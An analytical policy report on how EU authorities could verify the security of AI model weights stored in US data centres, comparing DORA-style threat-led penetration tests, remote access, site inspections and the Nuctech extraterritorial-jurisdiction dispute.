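The delegated regulation took effect only in July 2025, and the ECB's guide for large banks followed that November. If the three-year period started when DORA began to apply, the first round of tests should be complete by January 2028. A bank notified in July 2025 could have finished in about September 2026. Most first tests were therefore probably still under way or not yet started in early December 2026. The ECB does not appear to have published how many tests have been completed.

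Many banks will have had some practice, because authorities have used TIBER-EU for voluntary tests since 2018. But a voluntary test carried out since January 2025 does not count towards the new duty.

The ECB's latest annual review found cyber and ICT weaknesses at 92 per cent of banks, Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. The figure comes from the ECB's general supervision, so it does not show how banks perform in a test attack.

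### What success and failure mean

If the testers copy the customer record without help, they prove that at least one route to it exists, which the bank can hardly dispute, whatever its policies. If they need a leg-up, they prove only that an attacker who had already got as far as the leg-up took them could have copied the record.

If the testers fail, the test shows only that one team did not reach its objective in the time available and under the rules of the test. This result is more reassuring if the team was likely to find any weakness that existed. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the bank has a serious weakness, and that a team would find such a weakness half the time. After one failed attack, the chance that the bank has a serious weakness falls to 33 per cent. If a second, independent team also fails, it falls to 20 per cent.

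If the weakness is so well hidden that the team would find it only one time in twenty, a test that finds nothing lowers the chance that it exists only from 50 to 49 per cent. A foreign intelligence service with years to prepare would probably find such a weakness. So a test can give some assurance against attackers about as capable as the testers, but very little against a determined state.

The ECB's TIBER-EU framework notes that real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the legal and ethical limits that testers must respect. A TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail result, because its purpose is to show the firm its strengths and weaknesses and help it improve.

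Insiders are especially hard to imitate, because testers may not bribe, threaten or blackmail employees. The control team can give testers an ordinary employee's account, which shows how much damage a disloyal employee could do but not how easily someone could recruit one. Testers may try to enter a building if the firm formally agrees, but a test can also leave out physical entry, and then it provides no evidence about the building's physical security.

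The blue team's report is useful whether the testers succeed or fail. A bank that noticed the testers on the second day is in a better position than one that learned of them when the test ended, even if the testers reached the database at both banks. But this evidence also becomes outdated, because a bank may replace much of its software and staff in the three years before the next test.

### A marker file beside the weights

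A similar test could examine how well an AI provider protects its model weights. The method would need little adaptation, since the ECB's framework is open to other sectors and mentions telecommunications and utilities as examples. The provider would plant a harmless marker file as the target, because it would not want testers to take its real weights.

The provider would fill this file with random numbers and store it beside the weights, with the same encryption and access rules but a separate key. The file should be as large as the weights, which is about two terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. A smaller file would be easier to copy unnoticed, so the test would make the defences look worse than they are.

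A few people at the company would know about the test, and the AI Office would take the role that the ECB has in a bank test. The testers would try to copy the marker file to a computer outside the company. In one scenario, they could imitate a criminal group with no inside help. In another, they could imitate a disloyal engineer, using an account that the control team supplies. In a third, a tester could try to enter the data centre.

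Suppose the testers reach the file in the seventh week and start copying it. An alarm sounds after they have copied 40 gigabytes, 2 per cent of the file, but the engineer on duty mistakes the copying for a routine backup and closes the alert. The company would learn that its alarm works but its response procedure does not. A document review or an inspection of the settings would probably not show this.

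The test would cover the stored weights, but not the working copies in the memory of the chips that run the model. It would also be risky, because testers who can reach the marker file may also be able to reach the weights. They would have to stop at the marker, and a real thief might try to steal their access. DORA already requires testers to remove their tools and securely delete any passwords they obtained, and a test at an AI company would need at least the same precautions.

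If the weights are in a cloud company's data centre, the testers would also need that company's cooperation. Under DORA, a financial firm's contract with a supplier that supports a critical function must oblige the supplier to take part in TLPT. DORA also places the most important cloud companies under direct EU oversight. The AI Act contains no such contract rule, so an AI provider would have to negotiate the cloud company's participation.

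### What the AI Act has instead

The AI Act does require a kind of test attack. Under Article 55(1)(a), providers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously, for example by talking it into helping someone build a weapon. The AI Office can also run its own tests on a model under Article 92.

Adversarial testing examines how a model behaves, and its results don't depend on how securely the weights are stored. Refusing dangerous requests doesn't make a model harder to steal. Good test results are therefore no evidence that the company can protect the weights.

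The closest equivalent to TLPT is in the Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to test their own defences by attacking them. The AI Office can request the resulting reports under Article 91. Unlike a financial authority, it does not approve the scope or the testers in advance. A company could test mainly its office network and barely test the servers that hold the weights, and the AI Office might not find out until it read the report.

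## How far can EU inspectors reach outside the Union?

EU officials may not inspect a data centre in Texas unless the United States agrees. Under international law, a state may not exercise official powers on another state's territory without that state's consent or a treaty that allows it. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case in 1927. Some countries, such as Switzerland, make it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state on their soil without permission. An invitation from the company that owns the building is not enough alone, because the rule protects the state.

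A regulator has much more freedom to give orders to a company that does business in its territory. The Commission can order such a company to hand over documents it keeps abroad, and fine it if it refuses. The company's employees retrieve the documents, so Commission officials don't have to travel.

American authorities also demand records kept abroad. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) describes a dispute over an aircraft crash in Iowa. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order the French manufacturer, Aérospatiale, to produce documents kept in France, even though a French law restricted such disclosure. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also make cloud companies produce data in their control, wherever it is stored. The United States would therefore find it hard to object in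 principle if the EU demanded records from an American AI company.

Remote access is less clear, because an expert in Brussels who logs in to a server in Texas is searching a computer in the United States. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, lets criminal investigators open data in another country that has joined it with the "lawful and voluntary consent" of whoever may disclose the data. An AI provider that gives access to avoid a fine of 3 per cent of its turnover is not acting entirely voluntarily. But the convention deals with crime. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the provider itself gives the Commission access, so an evaluation looks more like an order to produce documents than a search abroad.

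### The Nuctech raids

The EU courts are now considering how far orders to produce data held abroad can go. The case concerns Nuctech, a Chinese company that makes full-body scanners and X-ray machines for airports. The Commission is investigating under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation whether Chinese state support has given Nuctech an unfair advantage in the EU.

The General Court of the European Union set out the facts of the raids in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024). From 23 to 26 April 2024, Commission officials inspected the offices of Nuctech's subsidiaries in Poland and the Netherlands. They asked for the mailboxes of several employees who were Chinese citizens. The subsidiaries replied that these emails were on the parent company's servers in China. The Commission asked them to place a "legal hold" on the mailboxes so that nothing would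 be deleted. In May it told them to provide the contents by the day the inspection resumed, which it later set for 27 May.

Two days after that date, the subsidiaries asked the General Court to annul the inspection decision and the later requests. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-284/24* (2024) lists their five arguments. In the first two, which concern territory, Nuctech argues that the Commission may not demand information from a company outside the EU under threat of penalties, and that compliance would force the group to break Chinese law. The others concern the privacy of business premises, the grounds for suspicion and the reasons given in the decision.

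Nuctech also relies on the wording of the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets inspectors demand information "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection". Nuctech says the emails were accessible to the parent company but not to the subsidiaries.

### What the courts have decided so far

The subsidiaries asked the General Court to suspend the inspection decision until it had ruled on the case. The Court's president refused on 12 August 2024. He reasoned that the Commission may apply EU law to conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU, so it must be able to request information from companies abroad. Otherwise companies could escape investigation by storing their data outside the EU.

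He noted that Nuctech had not explained why its European staff could not open the mailboxes from laptops connected to the Chinese servers. The company had warned that disclosing state secrets could bring up to seven years in prison, but it had not shown that the mailboxes contained any, or that it had asked the Chinese authorities for permission and been refused.

The vice-president of the Court of Justice rejected Nuctech's appeal on 21 March 2025. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*, he did so only because Nuctech had not shown that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. He did not examine whether its arguments on territory were plausible. The Court of Justice has therefore not endorsed the president's reasoning, and the president wrote that he was not prejudging the main case. Geopolitechs says the court established that the EU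 may demand whatever a European office can technically open, but neither order goes that far.

An enlarged panel of the General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), by Nuctech's law firm VBB, says that the dispute was about 21 mailboxes that Nuctech had archived in China before there was any suspicion against it. This could help Nuctech, because an employee in Warsaw who can open the mailbox she uses every day may still have no access to an archive that the parent company controls.

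Nuctech told the judges that officials had forced it to hand over digital information "under duress", according to MLex's *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid*. It is unclear whether this information included the 21 mailboxes. If it did, the subsidiaries were evidently able to obtain them, though perhaps only because the parent company agreed.

The case was still pending on 14 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), and the Court does not appear to have given judgment by early December. Meanwhile, the Commission opened an in-depth investigation of Nuctech in December 2025.

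The judgment could also matter for AI providers. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) expects it to influence other laws that give the Commission similar powers, including AI law. Most AI providers would have less use for the argument about accessibility, because the AI Office sends its requests to the provider itself, which can normally reach its own weights and security records. In Nuctech's case, the Commission had inspected two subsidiaries that depended on their parent. Any American provider could still make the broader argument that the EU may not use fines to obtain things from another country. The Commission would have a good answer, since the duties in the AI Act apply only to companies that choose to put a model on the EU market.

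### China forbids compliance

On 15 May 2026, a month after the hearing, China's Ministry of Justice declared the EU's cross-border measures against Nuctech improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. It banned all organisations and individuals from carrying them out or helping to do so. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first use of regulations that had been in force for little more than a month. The order covers lawyers, technicians and service providers as well as Nuctech itself.

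China issued a similar order on 19 August, as reported in China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026). It concerns the online retailer JD.com, which wants to buy Ceconomy, the German owner of the MediaMarkt and Saturn electronics shops. A third Chinese company, the wind turbine maker Goldwind, went to the General Court in May to challenge a written request for information. Goldwind's case may be the more useful precedent for AI models, because the AI Office also works mainly through written requests.

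China's order does not make the Commission's demands unlawful in the EU. The General Court's president wrote in 2024 that EU law, not Chinese law, determines whether such demands are valid. But the order could help a company that asks for a demand to be suspended. In 2024 and 2025 the judges found the risk of punishment in China too uncertain to justify suspension, and a company can now show them an explicit ban.

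If a company obeys its own government by withholding the information, Article 16 of the Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the Commission decide the case using the "facts available", and the result may be less favourable to the company than if it had cooperated. The Commission has long done this in trade cases. Geopolitechs describes an investigation of Chinese paper makers in about 2010, in which banks did not fully disclose their loan files. The Commission replaced the missing figures with higher interest rates from elsewhere, which made the loans look more heavily subsidised, and the EU courts upheld the decision.

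This works for subsidies because the Commission can estimate an interest rate from other loans, but it cannot use other data centres to estimate whether the guards at a particular one check badges at night. The AI Act also has no facts-available rule for model providers. If a provider refused to hand over its badge records, the Commission could fine it for the refusal but would still need other evidence to prove that its security was inadequate.

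### Inspections abroad by consent

Several EU laws allow officials to inspect premises outside the Union, but none allows it if the host state objects. The table compares four of these laws with the AI Act.

| EU rules | Whose agreement the inspectors need abroad | What happens if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Subsidies Regulation, Article 15 | The host government must have been notified and raise no objection | The Commission can decide on the facts available |
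| DORA, Article 36 | The company must consent, and the host authority must raise no objection | The overseers rely on the facts and documents they have |
| Clearing-house rules, Article 25 of Regulation 648/2012 | The company consents before it enters the market, and the host supervisor agrees to allow inspections | The company risks fines and the loss of its EU recognition |
| Banking supervision | The host supervisor, often under a standing agreement | The ECB can use its other powers over the bank |
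| AI Act, general-purpose models | No provision on inspections abroad | Not applicable |

Under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, the Commission may ask a company to consent to an inspection outside the Union but does not have to. It has little power over a company that refuses, however, because the fines for refusing an inspection apply to those ordered under Article 14, which covers premises in the Union (EUR-Lex). By contrast, the EU's newer rules on products made with forced labour allow the Commission to carry out checks outside the Union only if the company consents and the country's government has been notified and does not object, according to Better Regulation.

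The ECB's position is easier because bank supervisors need one another's cooperation. It signs agreements, usually called memoranda of understanding, with supervisors outside the EU. These typically cover the exchange of confidential information and visits to branches and subsidiaries. They are not treaties, so a host supervisor can still refuse a visit. But an authority that refused the ECB access to a German bank's branch in New York could meet resistance when it next wanted to visit an American bank's branch in Frankfurt. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, also expects host supervisors to give home supervisors access to local offices.

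AI supervision has no comparable exchange between authorities. The United States has no federal regulator that supervises the security of AI models as the Federal Reserve supervises banks, so the AI Office would have no obvious partner for an agreement. The Office also has less to offer in return, because most of the leading models on the European market come from American companies and few American users depend on European models.

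### Consent as the price of market access

Clearing houses stand between the buyer and the seller in a financial trade, so that neither loses money if the other goes bankrupt. If a large one failed, it could cause many banks to fail too. The EU therefore has special rules for non-EU clearing houses that are important to its financial stability, such as LCH in London.

Before such a clearing house can be recognised in the EU, it must sign a statement of unconditional consent to give the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) any document within three working days of a request and to let ESMA enter any of its business premises. It must also supply an independent lawyer's opinion that this consent is valid and enforceable under its own country's law. ESMA also needs an arrangement in which the host country's supervisors agree to allow inspections.

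Under this method, the parties must settle the legal questions before there is anything to investigate. If the host country's law forbids inspections, the lawyer's opinion should reveal it at the application stage, when the clearing house still wants the EU's approval. Nuctech had made no such promise before the inspectors arrived.

The United States used the same kind of pressure against China by threatening Chinese companies' access to American investors, which achieved much more than years of requests had. For years China prevented American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies whose shares traded in New York. A US law of 2020 threatened to ban trading in those shares if this continued. The two countries reached an agreement in August 2022, and that December the American audit regulator announced that it had been able to inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong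 fully for the first time.

A provider does not need the Commission's approval before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market, so the EU has no application to which it could attach a similar condition. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later, but Article 93 does not mention consent to inspections abroad.

### Cloud companies under DORA

Some of the companies that host AI models are already subject to EU inspections because banks use them too. DORA lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets) designate a technology supplier as a critical ICT third-party provider. They look at how many financial firms depend on the supplier, how important those firms are and how easily the firms could switch suppliers. One of the authorities then becomes the supplier's "lead overseer".

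The authorities published the first list on 18 November 2025. It has 19 companies:

- cloud and software companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP
- data centre and telecoms companies: Equinix, Digital Realty (with its subsidiary InterXion), Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange
- IT service companies: Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services
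- suppliers of financial data and software: Bloomberg, FIS and LSEG Data and Risk

DORA requires the authorities to update the list of critical suppliers every year. It includes the cloud arms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host many of the most capable models. AI developers that run their own data centres are not on it. An AI developer could be designated if enough banks came to depend on its models, and a supplier can also ask to be designated.

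Article 31 of DORA gives a critical supplier based outside the EU 12 months from its designation to set up a subsidiary in the Union. If it has not done so by then, financial firms may not use its services. For the first suppliers designated, this period ended in November 2026. The big American cloud companies had little to do, since the authorities had designated their existing European subsidiaries, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations. The subsidiary gives the overseers someone to deal with inside the EU, but DORA does not require the supplier to move its data or servers there.

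Under Article 39, the lead overseer can enter a critical supplier's offices, operation centres and other premises, normally after reasonable notice. It can arrive without notice in an emergency or if a warning would make the inspection ineffective. A supplier that refuses faces penalty payments of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with a turnover of 100 billion euros, the maximum would be about 2.7 million euros a day, or about 500 million over six months. As a last resort, national supervisors can also require banks to stop using the supplier.

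Article 36 extends some of these powers to premises in other countries. The overseer must first find that it cannot do its job through the subsidiary or at premises in the Union. The inspection must be necessary and directly related to services for financial firms in the EU. The supplier must consent, and the host country's authority must not object. Even then, inspectors may not seal rooms or records abroad. If an inspection abroad is not possible, the overseer must record how this affects its assessment and take that into account in its recommendations.

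The authorities designated the first suppliers only in November 2025, so 2026 was the first full year of this oversight. DORA does not require the authorities to announce individual inspections, and it is unclear how many they have carried out or whether any took place outside the EU.

### Why DORA does not protect model weights

Article 33 of DORA requires the lead overseer to assess, among other things, the physical security of a supplier's premises and data centres. If an AI model runs in the same Frankfurt building as a bank's payment system, the overseer's inspectors may therefore check the fence and badge readers that protect both.

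Inspections under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) are meant to find out whether a technology supplier could harm the financial firms that use it. Article 39 limits them to systems, networks and data used for, or contributing to, services to these firms. A cluster of chips in Indiana that trains models and serves no financial firm is outside this limit, even if its owner is designated as a critical supplier. Inspectors could still examine company-wide controls, such as staff background checks or password management software, because these also affect financial firms. Their findings would probably be relevant to the training cluster too.

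A model that a bank uses through the cloud, for example to answer customers' questions, is harder to classify. The servers that run it are part of a service to a financial firm, so inspectors could ask whether the service would survive a power cut and whether outsiders could read customers' messages. If someone stole the model's weights, they would only be making a copy, so the bank's assistant would keep working and no customer data need be lost. An overseer could reasonably treat the theft as a sign of poor security, but DORA does not require it to assess the danger of a criminal group having the model.

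The AI Office also could not count on receiving the inspectors' findings. The Commission has an observer in the forum that coordinates DORA oversight, but everyone who receives confidential information under DORA is bound by professional secrecy. DORA does not expressly allow the supervisors to pass an inspection report to the AI Office for use against a customer of the inspected company.

### The AI Act's representative in the Union

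The AI Act requires much less of a foreign company than DORA does. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it puts a general-purpose model on the market. The exception for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk. The representative can be a subsidiary, a law firm or a specialised agency with minimal office space.

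The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, cooperates with the AI Office, and gives it information on reasoned request. The AI Office may write to the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

Article 54 also requires the representative to verify that the provider has fulfilled its obligations, including those in Article 55 where they apply. Read literally, this means that a representative in Dublin or Brussels must check the physical security of a data centre in Texas, but the Act does not specify how. The provider must enable the representative to do its tasks, so a conscientious representative could insist on seeing audit reports or even on visiting. Most will probably rely on the provider's documents. The provider chooses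 and pays the representative, and Article 101 allows fines only on providers, so a careless representative risks little under the Act.

A provider outside the EU does not consent to an inspection by appointing a representative in the Union. Nor does the appointment make the model accessible there, since a representative such as a law firm is unlikely to have access to the weights. Officials who visited its office would find the technical documentation and some correspondence. The AI Office's new right of entry would not help them either, because it covers AI systems, not models, and applies only to premises in the Union.

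The representative gives the Commission an address where it can deliver a request or a decision without asking a foreign government for help, and the provider cannot plausibly claim that it never received it. If the provider does not pay a fine, the Commission can have it enforced against the provider's money and property in the EU, such as payments from European customers. The Commission could not expect much help from American courts, which do not normally enforce foreign fines.

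### What could the United States block?

The United States does not appear to have a general law like China's that lets the government forbid companies to cooperate with a foreign regulator. An American AI provider can usually answer the AI Office's questions about its security without breaking US law. Several narrower laws could still restrict cooperation, especially if the Commission asked for model weights or wanted to visit the provider's premises.

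Export controls are the most important of these. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Sending such weights to the Commission's experts in Brussels would have been an export. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. But it had made the rule under existing law, so it could introduce another without asking Congress. It could also act more quickly by sending a single company a letter imposing a licence requirement.

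For this reason, an evaluation is more robust if the weights stay in the United States than if the provider sends a copy. It is also safer, because any additional copy of the weights is a security risk. Remote access could still raise export questions if the experts could download the weights or read secret source code.

A visit can also count as an export under US rules, because a company "releases" technology to a foreigner if it lets them see equipment in a way that reveals controlled technical information. Walking past closed server racks would not reveal such information to an inspector, but receiving the detailed design of the chips or cooling system might, so the company's lawyers would want to know the inspector's nationality beforehand. Parts of a data centre that handle classified government work have their own rules, and a foreign official would be unlikely to be admitted.

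The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts the disclosure of users' messages, including to foreign governments. It is debatable how far the Act covers chatbot conversations, but a cautious provider would not let the Commission's experts read them. This could limit the employee-level access that the Commission may request, since some employees can see these conversations. It should not prevent the experts from examining the company's own weights, access lists or alarm records, as long as their account gives no access to user data.

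During an evaluation, the Commission can require a provider to switch off its logs, and the provider might object to that too. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, wrote to warn more than a dozen technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or data security at the request of a foreign government could break US law. The letter was about laws on online content and encryption, and it is not a ruling. But a provider ordered to stop recording who enters its systems could cite it to support an objection.

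The American government can also stop an inspection without using any of these laws, by refusing the inspectors entry to the country. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Earlier that year, President Trump had instructed officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations that they judged unfair to American companies. Neither measure affects the validity of a request under the AI Act, but both suggest that the government would be reluctant to admit EU officials to inspect an American laboratory, even if the company consented.

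## Which security facts stay unchecked when weights are in US data centres?

If a provider keeps its model weights in a US data centre, the AI Office can read the provider's documents and examine its software settings remotely. But it cannot confirm that the building keeps intruders out, that nobody has tampered with the servers, that no unregistered copies exist, or that the security team would notice a theft. Some of these facts would stay uncertain even if the Office could send inspectors to the site.

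### Where the weights are

Providers do not publish where they store their weights, but the location of their computing capacity is a good guide because the weights must be present wherever a model trains or runs. The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres through satellite images and permits, and the five with the most computing capacity are all in the United States. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, owns the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis. OpenAI uses Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic uses Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The other two belong to Meta and Microsoft.

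These data do not show which models are at which site. But most of American providers' known capacity is in the United States, so it is fairly safe to infer that they train and store their unreleased models mostly there.

The data centres often belong to other companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* that Anthropic will rent capacity at a campus in West Virginia for six years. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that two investors, Macquarie and GIC, will own other new American data centres that Anthropic plans to rent. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic among the users of Colossus 2. An inspector wanting to see every building that holds Anthropic's weights might need permission from several owners, including a competitor.

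Providers also run some of their released models in Europe. A provider that promises to process requests in the EU must have a copy of the weights there. At least three American providers make such promises:

- OpenAI has offered some business customers processing on European chips since January 2026, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). "Europe" here includes Switzerland and the whole European Economic Area, as OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* explains, so these copies could be outside the EU, for example in Norway. But Microsoft's cloud also offers OpenAI models in a zone limited to the EU, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).
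- Anthropic offers European processing through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* names Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 as the models available in this way. Lyall and Li (2026) announced Google's EU-wide version of the service in April.
- Google promises that requests sent to its EU addresses stay in the EU for processing, although Google Cloud makes different commitments for different models.

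A European internet address does not prove that a model runs in Europe. In July 2026 Microsoft offered Claude through an address in Sweden, but InfoQ found that the processing could take place in the United States. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* shows that customers in Frankfurt or Stockholm can use this more powerful Anthropic model only with worldwide routing, whereas American customers can keep their requests in North America. There may or may not be a copy of Fable 5.1 in Europe. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers who buy directly from Anthropic can choose only between American and worldwide processing.

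Inspecting the Frankfurt data centre would be worthwhile, because a thief can use weights copied there just as well as weights copied in Texas. But the inspection would reveal nothing about how unreleased models are protected, and those may be the most dangerous ones.

Mistral is in a different position because its premises are in the EU. Laurent (2026) reports in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* that the company borrowed 830 million dollars in March 2026 to buy 13,800 AI chips for its own data centre near Paris. It plans to build up to a gigawatt of capacity by 2030, according to its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. The AI Office cannot inspect this data centre to check the security duty either, but EU legislators could change that without American consent. Not all of Mistral's weights are in its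 own buildings, though, since Google Cloud lists Mistral Medium 3 among the models it serves.

### What strong protection requires

The usual yardstick for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND. It identifies 38 ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company. The report also defines five security levels. According to *Security*, a 2025 talk on data centres and model weights, level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target. The EU's Code of Practice sets a minimum goal of protecting against insiders and non-state outsiders, which is roughly comparable to level 3.

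*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn level 5 into detailed requirements, with the aim that AI companies reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The first version has 43 controls and concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead. Much of what level 5 requires is therefore hard to check through documents and remote access.

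Level 5 is still a goal. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), by RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposed a national effort to reach it, which suggests that the leading laboratories had not yet done so.

The task force behind the standard divides level 5 into cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Together with the measures in the Code of Practice, this suggests seven facts that a regulator would want to establish:

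- Physical barriers: only staff who need to reach the servers can do so.
- Hardware integrity: nobody has altered the servers or attached anything to them, either in the hall or on the way from the factory.
- Inventory: the provider knows where every copy is, including backups.
- Export limits: the software lets only a few approved people move the weights out of the protected systems.
- Insider controls: the provider vets and supervises these people, and none of them can do serious harm alone.
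- Network isolation: the machines that hold the weights have no connections except those that the provider has approved.
- Detection: the security team notices an intruder and reacts before the whole file is gone.

Strong protection needs all seven. The best doors in Texas are no use if a contractor can download the weights at home.

### Which method can confirm which fact?

In the table, "confirms" means a method can establish the fact for the systems it covers at the time of the check. "Partly" means it can provide useful evidence but leaves an important gap. The ratings are judgements and assume that skilled people use each method on its own.

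| Fact | Documents | Remote infrastructure access | Visit to an EU office | Visit to the US data centre | Controlled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical barriers | Partly | No | No | Confirms | Partly |
| Hardware integrity | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Inventory of copies | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Export limits | Partly | Confirms | Partly | No | Partly |
| Insider controls | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
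| Network isolation | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Detection of intrusions | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Confirms |

Hardware integrity is difficult to verify because even a small change can compromise it. Some modern chips can send a signed statement of their identity and the software they run (attestation). An expert in Brussels can check the signature to confirm that the chip is genuine, but this would not reveal a recording device clipped to the cable beside it. An inspector in the data centre might notice the device but could not see a change inside a chip. A controlled attack shows whether testers can tamper with a server, but it does not show whether someone has already done so.

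No method can confirm that the inventory is complete, because that would mean showing that no other copies exist anywhere. The speaker in *Security* said in 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Inspectors at an office in Dublin could find an unlisted copy on such a laptop, and experts with remote access could find one in a forgotten backup. Either discovery would prove the inventory wrong.

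Network isolation is easier to establish by combining remote access with a site visit. Remote access shows which connections the system is configured to use, but does not reveal an unregistered modem that someone has plugged in. A visitor can trace the cables but cannot tell what the software allows through them. An inspector who used both methods could confirm that the part examined was isolated, at least on that day.

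Inspectors who visit an EU office cannot confirm any of the seven facts. They can still gather candid evidence, but only if people who work with the weights or the alarms are based there.

The AI Office's present powers over models cover only the first two columns. It can confirm the export limits and gather partial evidence on the rest, but its only evidence on physical barriers is the provider's own documents.

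The checks in the second column can also become impossible at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models and barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). An EU expert would presumably have lost access too, whether working in Brussels or in a US data centre.

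### "No single employee can copy the weights out"

A provider might well make this claim to the AI Office. It covers every employee and every route, not just one setting, so a single exception makes it false. Suppose the provider encrypts its disks and uses an export tool that releases the weights only after two people approve.

The Office first asks for documents. The provider sends its policy and a log of the past year's 62 exports, each with two approvers. The log looks fine, but one engineer may control both approving accounts. The Office may notice this if it compares the accounts with the staff list. It will not notice if an engineer can copy the file without the export tool, because the log records only exports made with the tool.

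Next, an expert uses remote access to request an export with only one approval, and the tool blocks it. She then looks up who can change the two-person rule and finds that three engineers can each do it alone. Any of them could switch the rule off, copy the weights and switch the rule back on. The documents would probably not have revealed this serious weakness.

Even if the provider corrects this and she finds nothing else, there may still be a backup server outside the part of the network she can see. A technician at the cloud company may also have deeper access to the machines than the provider does. In that case the claim would be literally true, since the technician is not the provider's employee, but the weights would be no safer.

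Assuming the law allowed inspectors to ask about this, they might meet an engineer at the provider's Dublin office who often acts as second approver and admits that he leaves his password with a colleague at weekends, so the colleague can give both approvals for an export. No settings page would show that. But if everyone who handles the weights works in San Francisco, the Dublin staff may honestly tell inspectors that they know of no problem, even though they could not have known of one.

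At the data centre in the United States, inspectors watch two technicians replace a broken disk. Both have to use their badges, and they destroy the old disk on the spot. This makes it less likely that one person could walk out with a disk, at least during the day shift. At night, a technician might borrow a colleague's badge. An engineer could also copy the weights over the network without entering the building.

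Finally, a tester receives an ordinary engineer's account and spends twelve weeks trying to copy a marker file. Copying it would disprove the claim, but a failed attempt tests only one kind of account. A large company may have 40 different sets of access rights, and the engineers who can change the two-person rule may have a different set from the tester's.

Remote access is probably the best single method for checking this claim, because most of the routes run through software. It would also improve the test attack, since the experts could tell the testers which accounts are worth trying.

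### Are visits too short and too easy to stage?

A sceptic could object, largely correctly, that inspectors stay for only a few days, that the provider can prepare for them, and that walking around a building does not show whether it would withstand a foreign intelligence service.

A provider can stage good behaviour for an inspection more easily than it can change how its data centre is built. Guards will check every badge while officials are watching, but a provider cannot move a wall or recable a hundred racks overnight. Inspectors can also choose which machines to open after they arrive. If 8 of a provider's 400 servers have an unauthorised device attached and inspectors open 40 servers at random, they have a 57 per cent chance of finding at least one device. If only one server has a device, the chance is 10 per cent.

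Random checks are much better at exposing carelessness than espionage, because a careless company is likely to have many defects, whereas a spy needs only one device. Inspectors could open all 400 servers, but this would take longer and disrupt the service, and they might still not recognise a well-disguised device.

None of the five methods can show that a provider would withstand an attack by a state. Thiergart and colleagues write that level 5 attackers have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, so neither inspectors nor hired testers would know everything to look for. A visit can still show that a provider falls short. If inspectors find a side door propped open, the provider has not reached level 5, and probably not level 3 either, whatever it claims in its documents. A visit without findings proves much less, and the AI Office would have to take care that the provider did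 not present it to customers as a certificate.

### Lessons from research on AI agreements between states

Researchers have examined data-centre inspections mainly as a way for states to check that other states are keeping an AI agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses inspections, cameras, satellite images, information from suppliers, whistleblowers and ways to track chips as they change owners.

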